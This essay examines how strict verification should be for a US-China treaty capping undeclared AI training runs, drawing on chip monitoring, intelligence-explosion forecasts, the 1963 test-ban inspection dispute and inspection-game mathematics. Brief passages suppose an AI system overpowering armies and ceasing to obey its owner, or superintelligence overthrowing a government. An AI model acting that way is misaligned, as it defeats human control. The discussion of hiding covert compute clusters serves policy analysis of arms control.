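# Setting AI verification standards when experts disagree on whether secret AI gains would be decisive

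## What a detection requirement specifies and why experts disagree about the stakes

Verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement are keeping it. Governments have used satellites, inspectors and espionage to do this for missiles and nuclear material for decades, and researchers are now working out how to do it for artificial intelligence. No monitoring system catches everything, so before two states sign a limit on AI, they have to agree on a detection requirement. It specifies how large a secret violation their monitors must catch, how reliably and how soon, and how many false accusations the states will tolerate. How strict it should be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating undetected, and AI experts disagree widely about that.

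The reference agreement comes from Daley (2026), *Proving the Negative*. It concerns training runs, the long computations in which thousands of chips turn data into an AI model. Neither the United States nor China could carry out a run above a set amount of computation on covered chips without declaring it in advance and having it monitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when the evidence pointed to a breach. Each side could train as large a model as it liked, so long as the other side knew. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible where neither government expects a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly.

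### The four parts of a detection requirement

In the reference agreement, size means the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must catch. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, though it is often easier to think in chips. Nvidia's H100, the common yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month and a run of 10²⁶ in nine or ten months. There is no consensus on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and the four that specify a hard cap on training set it at values from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

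Probability is the chance that monitors catch a violation of that size if one occurs. Time is how long they take to raise the alarm after the violation starts. The time that matters is the warning time, between the alarm and the point when the violator can use what it gained. Daley points out that if a regime detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the other side gets information but no warning. A finished model is a file, so inspectors cannot take back every copy.

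A monitor could reach any detection probability by sounding the alarm constantly, so the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms. Under the reference agreement, an alarm leads to a request for access, often to a site that also holds commercial or military secrets. A few requests prompted by false alarms would give opponents of the agreement a good argument for leaving it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has put numbers on all four parts. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA bases its deadlines for detection on how long a state would need to turn the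 material into bomb components, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors commonly plan their sampling for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90%, and generally keep the probability of a false alarm to about 1%.

Tightening any of these terms requires more inspection work, and the agency's sampling formula gives a rough measure of how much. From a store of N similar containers, inspectors check n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the accepted probability of missing a diversion and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to collect the significant quantity. If that quantity is 8 kg of plutonium and each of 100 containers holds 2 kg, D is 4. Inspectors must then check 16 containers for a 50% chance of detection and 44 for a 90% chance. For a 90% chance of detecting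 a 4 kg diversion, they must check 69.

Engineers know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA starts from that amount. Nobody knows how much computation a decisive AI system needs, and the amount falls as algorithms improve. Daley argues from the history of nuclear test bans that, even with good instruments, the evidence only narrows the range of reasonable standards, and that political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

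### What monitors can see

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide monitoring into two tasks. Monitors must confirm both that declared computing was what its owner said it was and that nobody is computing on a large scale without declaring it.

On paper, there are many ways to verify declared work. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips ran, network taps could record the data passing between them, and power meters could show whether a site's energy use fits its declared workload. A verifier could also rerun parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how to combine these methods so that an operator accounts for its chips' hours until too few remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Few of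 these methods would yet withstand a determined state's efforts to evade them. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-level and network-level methods to be open to circumvention until much more research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

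How easily monitors can detect an undeclared computing site depends on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, monitors cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The evidence is thin, since the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

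Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. One company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory onwards. They would still have to deal with chips sold before any agreement, perhaps a million of which have no traceable owner, and with distributed training, in which many small sites work on one model over ordinary network links.

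Better algorithms are even harder to monitor. A team that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the computation falls below the threshold without breaking any rule. As Daley notes, models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare. The training computation that the reference agreement monitors therefore becomes a less reliable warning sign of capability over time.

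### What would make a hidden lead decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals, who can no longer catch up or resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called it a "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as enough to achieve complete world domination. Daley uses a less extreme term, "durable and decisive first-mover advantage". Even this is a problem for the reference agreement, because a government that expects to gain such an advantage has little reason to let a rival monitor its work.

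A covert project is AI development that one party hides from the others. It can win a decisive advantage only if AI improves itself quickly, the resulting lead turns into military or economic dominance, and the project can do this with few enough chips to stay hidden. People can agree on one of these conditions and disagree on the rest.

### How fast AI would improve itself

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the next round of research faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence on this loop, much of which concerns the returns to research effort, called r. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to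 date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in step with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, so progress keeps accelerating, and about 19% more time if r is 0.8, so progress keeps slowing. The review finds, from limited data and stylised assumptions, that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. It adds that the productivity gains from automating research have not reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

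In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) uses recent progress in mathematics to argue that AI development will speed up. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours. They did it without posing deep new questions or founding new fields, where mathematicians find much of the value of their subject. Patel argues that AI companies don't need either, because they want recipes that measurably work, and persistent trial and error finds those. There are already signs of this at Anthropic, where the evaluation group METR spent three months. METR concluded that the company's rate of progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in a year, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to the company's own use of AI.

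The best reason for doubt is limited computing power. New ideas in AI need testing, and tests use chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that software improvements alone cannot sustain an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Another objection, from the critic Cindy Wu, is that most of the work is choosing a measure of progress that a system cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research has many good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. That is a fair answer on measurement, but it does not address the shortage of chips, which matters more for a treaty that counts chips.

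More measurement may not settle this disagreement soon. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) because observers could disagree about what the same test results on automated research implied.

### Whether a lead becomes dominance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that if projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party took the lead in AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's argument more asserted than demonstrated. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units. One country may have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories, and a benchmark lead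 can disappear with the next model release.

This argument is persuasive about the leads of a few months that companies take from one another today, but weaker against a fast takeoff, where the gap might amount to years of research. Bauschard also allows that one specific gap could be serious, where one side has a system able to attack weapons and infrastructure through cyberspace in ways the other side could neither detect nor repair. Such an attack needs no new factories and benefits from surprise.

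Secrecy also raises the value of a lead because rivals cannot respond to a lead they have not noticed. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought US companies were close to human-level AI. Bauschard also asks why a system strong enough to overpower armies and industries would keep obeying its owner. It might not, in which case the cheating state would gain nothing, but the state that failed to detect the project would be no safer.

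### Whether few chips are enough

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be about 0.05% of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Anyone who thinks AI research needs large experiments will expect such a small project to fall behind. A larger project would be harder to hide, because its power supply, cooling and procurement could be noticed and its staff might talk.

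On the other side, falling compute requirements make the smallest dangerous cluster smaller each year, and distributed training lets its owner spread it across multiple sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that both trends go badly for the verifier, so that their proposals still work if they do. A cheating state would not have to start from nothing, since it could copy its best declared model to the hidden site and use it there. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a workforce made up largely of AI systems might also keep secrets better than a human one.

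If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, a small cluster might be enough to start one. But a rival with similar software and a thousand times the chips could go through the same process faster, unless a treaty halted or capped its development. The reference agreement requires projects to be declared but lets them keep growing, so a cheat would have to outpace them as well as stay hidden. The same hidden cluster is therefore more dangerous under a cap than under a duty to declare.

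### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in April and May 2026. Its demanding milestone for artificial general intelligence is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

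Those dates may already be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Patel's view moved much further. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans) was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027.

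Two weeks later Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put the question to Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that improvements in software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, would set off a runaway loop within three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil also sees around a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such a loop above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automatic in 2027. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

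These numbers differ partly because the questions differed. The panel's milestone requires a product on sale at a tolerable price, whereas a secret state project doesn't have to sell anything and could matter years earlier. Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree, though both consider the difference modest.

None of these forecasts estimates what a negotiator wants to know, the chance that a hidden project of a given size would prove decisive. For a project to be decisive, all three conditions must hold. Suppose one adviser gives a 15% chance of a fast takeoff, in the middle of Erdil's range, then 50% for dominance if that happens and 20% for success with few chips if both do. The combined chance is 1.5%. Another adviser who says 55%, 80% and 50% arrives at 22%. Only the two takeoff figures draw on published forecasts, but moderate differences on each question leave the advisers almost fifteenfold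 apart on the probability that sets the detection requirement.

Negotiators could respond to that gap with any of three standards. A worst-case standard sets the detection requirement as if a successful covert project would be decisive. An expected-loss tolerance weights each outcome by its probability and allows some undetected cheating. An adaptive standard changes the requirement, following an agreed rule, when agreed kinds of evidence of AI capability appear.

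## The test-ban inspection dispute of 1963

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about requirements for detecting tests. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would allow three inspections a year of suspicious sites on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty the three countries signed that August did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspection.

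### Telling a test from an earthquake

Distant sensors can pick up a nuclear explosion in the open air. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States identified the first blast almost at once with acoustic instruments. An underground explosion is harder to recognise because it produces seismic waves, as earthquakes do. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in the 1988 *Executive Summary* of its study of test monitoring, separates detection (noticing a tremor and locating it) from identification (working out what caused it). Most tremors are easy to rule out because they start too deep or in a place where nobody could have put a bomb. For the rest, seismologists compare types of wave. An explosion pushes outwards equally in all directions and sends out compressional waves, whereas an earthquake also generates shear waves because two blocks of rock slip past each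 other. Small explosions are the hardest to identify because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed in Geneva that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how US Air Force analysts then concluded from new American tests that the Soviet Union had far more bomb-sized earthquakes than the experts had assumed. President Eisenhower's science adviser used their figures to argue that the United States would have to inspect some 1,715 tremors a year to have more than a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of small tests. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the American numbers. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number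 of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come to light.

### What inspectors would add

Inspectors would visit the sites of a few of the tremors that instruments could not explain. By February 1963, after a large American research programme in seismology, officials expected far fewer unexplained tremors. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 a year and thought intelligence could explain up to half of them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Twelve days later, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told President Kennedy that there would be about 60, and that six to ten inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded McNamara's remarks in his notes of the meeting, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum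 for the Record, February 19* (1963).

Such a small number of visits could be enough because the Americans did not expect to catch every test. Foster's staff thought the Soviets could probably hide one test, or perhaps a few, but not a series long enough to be useful. One American weapons laboratory estimated that it would need six or eight tests to turn a new fusion device into even a limited weapon.

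A rough calculation shows how likely each quota was to expose cheating. Suppose that six of 60 suspicious tremors in a year are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits give a 28% chance of catching at least one of the six, and seven visits give 54%. If intelligence first rules out 30 of the earthquakes, the chances rise to 50% and 83%. Any particular test has only a 12% chance of being discovered under seven visits without help from intelligence. The true odds were probably lower, since General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that inspectors would find the right spot. Seven visits are clearly better than three, but the arithmetic doesn't show that seven would be safe and three unsafe. That depends on how small a chance of being caught would still deter a government, a problem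 that US officials also gave to game theorists.

Every visit would also bring foreigners into a closed country. At a White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said inspection was a way to bring in spies, and Burr and Montford think he was partly right. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan of 1955, which would have let each side fly reconnaissance aircraft over the other's territory, had raised the same problem. SIPRI's 1985 study *The politics of verification* points out that the United States then had the weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces but lacked good target data, which those flights would have supplied.

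In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable security precautions during the inspectors' journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. Khrushchev was not persuaded, and when Western negotiators suggested similar safeguards in Moscow in July 1963, he compared their offer to a cat's promise not to eat the mice or the bacon in the room.

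### Three or seven

The United States began by asking for 20 inspections a year in 1960, a fifth of the unidentified tremors above an agreed magnitude. It lowered this to between 12 and 20, then to between 8 and 10, and by April 1963 to seven. The Soviet Union first offered three in July 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again in December 1962.

Khrushchev seems to have believed that this last offer met the American terms. He had understood from a Soviet deputy foreign minister's talk with the US negotiator Arthur Dean that Washington would accept two to four visits. Kennedy replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary in general, and that he had conceded two or three visits only to get an agreement. Kennedy privately authorised Foster to settle for five, but the Soviets would not go above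 three.

In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota of inspections covering several years, which either side could use more flexibly. Their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), also says that Moscow wanted to fix the number before working out the details, while London and Washington would not fix a number until they knew how inspectors would do their work. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, put the proposed total at 30, or slightly more than four visits a year. That was close to the three Moscow had offered, but Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on the number would have been enough, given everything else in dispute.

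In July Khrushchev withdrew his concessions on inspection and proposed to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could rely on its own instruments to detect violations. The three governments quickly agreed. Their treaty ended the fallout from their own tests, but it also made underground testing routine.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

Much of the American debate concerned a method of cheating called cavity decoupling. A bomb set off in a large cavity deep underground passes less of its energy into the surrounding rock, so the seismic waves are weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out the theory in 1959. Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton explosion could hypothetically look like a half-kiloton one, and Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

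The theory of decoupling was sound, but it was much less clear that anyone could put it into practice. The physicist Robert Bacher, who led a government review, said the theory had withstood severe scrutiny, but he was sceptical that it could be used because hiding even ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. John McCloy, who advised the government on disarmament, thought the difficulties of digging such a hole were almost insurmountable. But a few months later Harold Brown, the scientific adviser to the American negotiators, wrote that decoupling was much easier than people had thought.

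Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist who wanted testing to continue, argued that the possibility of hidden tests made a comprehensive ban unworkable. Supporters of a ban stressed how hard it would be to build a cavity to muffle a test, and what a cheat stood to lose if caught. Some supporters overstated their case. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, wrongly called the cavern theory disproven. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) still lists decoupling, the use of a cavity to muffle a test, as one of the two most serious ways to cheat, though better seismic data have made it easier to detect.

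### Who decides what is adequate

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification, for the view that evidence narrows the choice of standard without settling it. The limits of instruments and the costs of evasion rule out some positions, but Gallagher sees "adequate" verification as ultimately a political settlement. According to the retailer Mighty Ape's description of Gallagher's book, Gallagher also finds that the assumptions behind US verification policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements.

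The American record fits this account well. Washington did ask for fewer inspections as its seismologists found that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests, but the Soviets took the same findings to mean that no inspections were necessary. Seismology also doesn't explain why Kennedy asked for seven inspections but was willing to accept five. Inside the US government, officials who had seen the same evidence judged it by different standards. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would accept an imperfect system if it gave a reasonable level of deterrence, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

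Gallagher's argument explains less about Moscow's position. As SIPRI observes, American leaders had to decide on the least verification they could accept, and Soviet leaders on the most they could tolerate. Washington's seven inspections were therefore a minimum, while Moscow's three were a maximum. Better seismographs could reduce the number of inspections Washington needed, but they did not ease Khrushchev's fear of spies.

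A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, after an international Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades developing ways to monitor one. By then the instruments were highly likely to detect any test above one kiloton. American opponents still said nobody could verify the treaty, and Senate Republicans blocked it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Sidney Drell testified that the treaty "can be effectively verified". *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a Cold War paper, had called a verifiable comprehensive ban a contradiction in terms because no technology can give absolute assurance about very small explosions. Drell and the paper could both be right about the instruments because they used "verify" in different senses.

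### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American governments later named two of these standards. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification was "adequate" if US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough for the United States to respond. Harold Brown, by then Carter's defence secretary, defended the standard by arguing that a cheater would face what he called a double bind, because cheating small enough to go unnoticed would be too small to matter, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time.

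The Reagan administration wanted verification to be "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, kept the requirement to detect real threats in time and added that treaties should make ambiguous situations less likely. He also wanted negotiators to choose the strategically important limits first and then devise ways to verify them, even if satellites and other remote sensors were not enough. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, this meant emphasizing on-site inspection in practice. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed treaties in 1974 and 1976 limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but under this stricter approach the Senate did not consent to them until September 1990, after nearly a decade of debate and a new set of verification protocols, according to van der Vink and Paine.

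SIPRI dismisses the change of word as largely symbolic but finds a real disagreement behind it. People who thought each side's ability to retaliate made small advantages useless could accept small violations, while those who thought even a slight lead in weapons brought political power could not. SIPRI sides with the first group, arguing that no one could meet a demand to prove the complete absence of cheating.

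Even a sensible tolerance can be hard to defend in public. Under one proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives, verification would have been adequate if monitors could detect secret production of more than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. Secret production below that limit might have changed the military balance very little, but it could have given the Soviet Union enough material for 1,000 extra weapons a year. Brown warned that any president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

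### How far the case applies to AI

In 1963, people who agreed that some cheating on a test ban would go undetected disagreed about how much it would matter, as people do about AI now. McNamara thought a ban would favour the United States, which was ahead and would stay ahead if both sides stopped testing. McCone believed that the Soviets could escape detection by spreading a careful series of tests over several places, and learn something useful from them. Better detectors could not settle that disagreement, just as negotiators will not be able to determine from better chip monitoring whether 10,000 hidden H100s are enough for a decisive lead.

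AI verification also involves a trade-off between assurance and secrecy, and Daley expects AI to make it worse. Software that helps monitors spot a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the data they collect. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side with more doubt about its compliance and gives the agreement's opponents there a reason to demand more access.

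The comparison with AI fails on the stakes, because no one in the American debate expected a single hidden test to be decisive. Both sides already had large arsenals, and in 1962 US analysts judged it unlikely that Soviet testing would produce a breakthrough that greatly increased Moscow's influence. Even McCone feared a series of tests that would improve Soviet weapons, and monitors would have several chances to detect a series. If one covert AI project could be decisive, the relevant figure is closer to the 12% chance of catching a single test than to the 54% chance of catching one of six. A training run lasts for months, which gives monitors longer to notice it, but it produces no signal like a seismic wave that instruments in other countries could record.

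The negotiators of 1963 could also drop the part they could not verify and still have a treaty worth signing. An AI agreement could do the same by covering only large, visible data centres, but anyone who thinks a small cluster could start an intelligence explosion would expect it to miss the most dangerous projects.

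## The inspection game when the gain from cheating is unknown

The negotiators of 1963 argued over three inspections or seven but never settled how likely detection must be before a government decides against cheating. Game theorists were already working on the problem. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, the RAND Corporation mathematician Melvin Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should spread a few visits over a longer series of events, such as tremors under a test ban. Game theorists call his model and later ones based on it inspection games. The smallest case can be solved by hand, and a simple extension shows how much the answer depends on what a cheating state expects to gain.

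### One inspection over two periods

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends Dresher's model, in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspected state may break the rules once, in any period, or not at all. A visit during the violation always exposes it, and a visit at any other time finds nothing. The state can count the visits, so it knows how many remain. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is no violation. The state's score is the reverse.

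With two periods and one visit, the first period can go four ways. The table gives the inspector's score for each.

| First period | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The entries for a violation are the scores for catching it or missing it. If the state complies while the inspector visits, no visit is left for the second period and the state can violate safely, so the inspector scores −1. If the state complies while the inspector waits, the inspector will certainly visit in the second period, so the state has no reason to violate and the score is 0.

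If the state knew when the visit would come, it would violate in the other period, so the inspector has to choose at random, visiting in the first period with some probability p. The inspector's average score is −p if the state complies in that period and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if it violates. The inspector can guarantee the best average score by making the two equal, which gives p = 1/3 and a score of −1/3. The state also has to randomize, and the same calculation from its side gives a probability of 1/3 for violating in the first period. When both play this way, the state cheats successfully four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and doesn't cheat at all in the other four.

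For n periods and m visits, the inspector's average score is −C(n−1, m) divided by the sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. If the periods are the 60 suspicious tremors that McNamara expected each year, three visits give a score of −0.90 and seven give −0.77. A score of −1 would mean the state was sure to get away with one hidden test, so neither quota offered much protection against a single violation.

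### Announcing the odds of a visit

In Dresher's game, the inspector would rather catch a violation than see the state comply. That preference fits a government poorly, because catching a treaty partner cheating usually means losing the treaty. As von Stengel recounts, Michael Maschler changed the payoffs in 1966 so that a detected violation is worse for both sides than compliance. He also let the inspector announce the probability of an inspection in advance.

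Suppose the inspector scores −½ for catching a violation and −1 for missing one, while the state still gains 1 if its violation succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. If neither side announces anything, the inspector visits first with probability 1/3, as before. The state now violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average score drops to −2/3.

Now suppose the inspector announces the same one-in-three odds and leaves the decision to a random draw that the state can check. At those odds the state does equally well by complying or violating, and slightly higher odds would make complying strictly better. In Maschler's solution the state therefore complies as long as a visit remains, and the inspector's average loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3 with no additional visits.

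The inspector has to be bound by the draw, because once the state is complying, the inspector would prefer to save the visit. The state can also cheat without risk of inspection after the last visit. Any quota that both sides can count down has this weakness, including the annual quotas of 1963. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could replace the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency and a public random draw.

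Real inspectors also make mistakes. *Inspection games in arms control*, a survey of the field, traces the use of statistical decision theory in these models to nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check accounts of nuclear material. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing. An inspector with a noisy measurement must choose how large a discrepancy should raise the alarm, balancing missed violations against false accusations. The difference from an ordinary statistical test is that a violator can choose a way of cheating that looks like noise.

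### How likely detection has to be

The sequence of visits can be left out to get a simple condition for deterrence. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected, loses C if monitors detect it, and gets 0 if it complies. With a detection probability of P, cheating is worth (1 − P)G − PC on average. Cheating does not pay if

P ≥ G/(G + C).

In an invented example, the penalty C is 4. If a covert AI project would bring a modest gain of 1, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the project would bring a decisive advantage worth 100, deterrence requires a 96% chance. A state that is unsure which gain to expect will weigh the two by their probabilities. If it gives the larger gain a 5% probability, its expected gain is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95, and deterrence requires about a 60% chance of detection.

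| Credence in the larger gain | Expected gain | Detection needed if C = 4 | Detection needed if C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 2.5 | 38% | 6% |
| 5% | 5.95 | 60% | 13% |
| 22% | 22.8 | 85% | 36% |
| 50% | 50.5 | 93% | 56% |
| 100% | 100 | 96% | 71% |

With the smaller penalty, most of the increase comes at low credences. Raising a state's credence that a hidden project would be decisive from zero to 5% adds 40 percentage points to the requirement, while raising it from 50% to certainty adds about three. Persuading a sceptical state that there is a 5% chance would therefore change the requirement much more than giving proof to a state that already thinks it as likely as not. The two advisers whose estimates came to 1.5% and 22% would recommend requirements of 38% and 85%.

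The same condition gives the largest gain that a given level of monitoring deters. The IAEA usually plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90%, which deter gains of up to a quarter of the penalty, the whole penalty and nine times the penalty, respectively. A 99% chance of detection deters gains of up to 99 times the penalty. At any probability below 100%, a large enough gain makes cheating worthwhile, so if G has no upper limit and C stays fixed, only certain detection deters cheating. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent control of the world is close to saying that G has no limit.

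The penalty could grow with the gain instead. If it were always four times as large, a 20% chance of detection would deter every violation, and the two states would not need to agree on how much a hidden project was worth. Von Stengel's extension of Dresher's model depends on a similar assumption. It allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on the rewards or on how many violations have succeeded. Von Stengel proves that the result fails without this proportion. For AI, the proportion is hardest to maintain for the largest gains, because other states could no longer punish a state that had a decisive advantage.

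False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating because they make compliance less rewarding. If monitors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability A, and it then suffers the full penalty C, compliance is worth −AC instead of 0. The required detection probability becomes (G + AC)/(G + C). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, a false-alarm rate of one in five raises it from 20% to 36%, while a rate of 1% raises it only to 20.8%.

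This analysis treats a government as a single decision-maker that cares only about its average payoff. A cautious leader might be deterred by less, but a leader who expected the rival to cheat first might not be deterred at all, because complying would also risk defeat.

### Deterring a cheat and surviving one

Deterrence depends on the gain, G, that the potential cheat believes cheating would bring, but the other side's safety depends on what the project would actually achieve, which neither government knows.

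Suppose a government thinks AI progress will be slow and values a hidden project at 1. A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a new leader may disagree and start a project, or a military laboratory may start one without permission. If takeoff then turns out to be fast, the rival has an 80% chance of missing a decisive project. Conversely, a government that wrongly expects a small cluster to give it world dominance will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 96%, even though its rival would lose little if it did. Whoever sets the requirement therefore has to guess both the facts and the other side's belief about them, which that side may want to hide.

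*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates deterrence from safety in a model of two countries that agree to restrain AI development. Evidence of a secret advance turns up at random at an average rate of m findings a month. The other country has w months in which a finding is still useful, so its chance of getting one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the agreement, the country that is behind has a window of 12 months. On the model's assumed payoffs, deterrence requires only about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. This rate gives a 32% chance of detection within the window, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

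Holding its chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. The two countries might reject that much monitoring, because in the model neither will join if verification uses up more than it gains from cooperating. The rate needed to keep both countries safe may therefore be higher than either will accept, even when a lower rate would deter them both.

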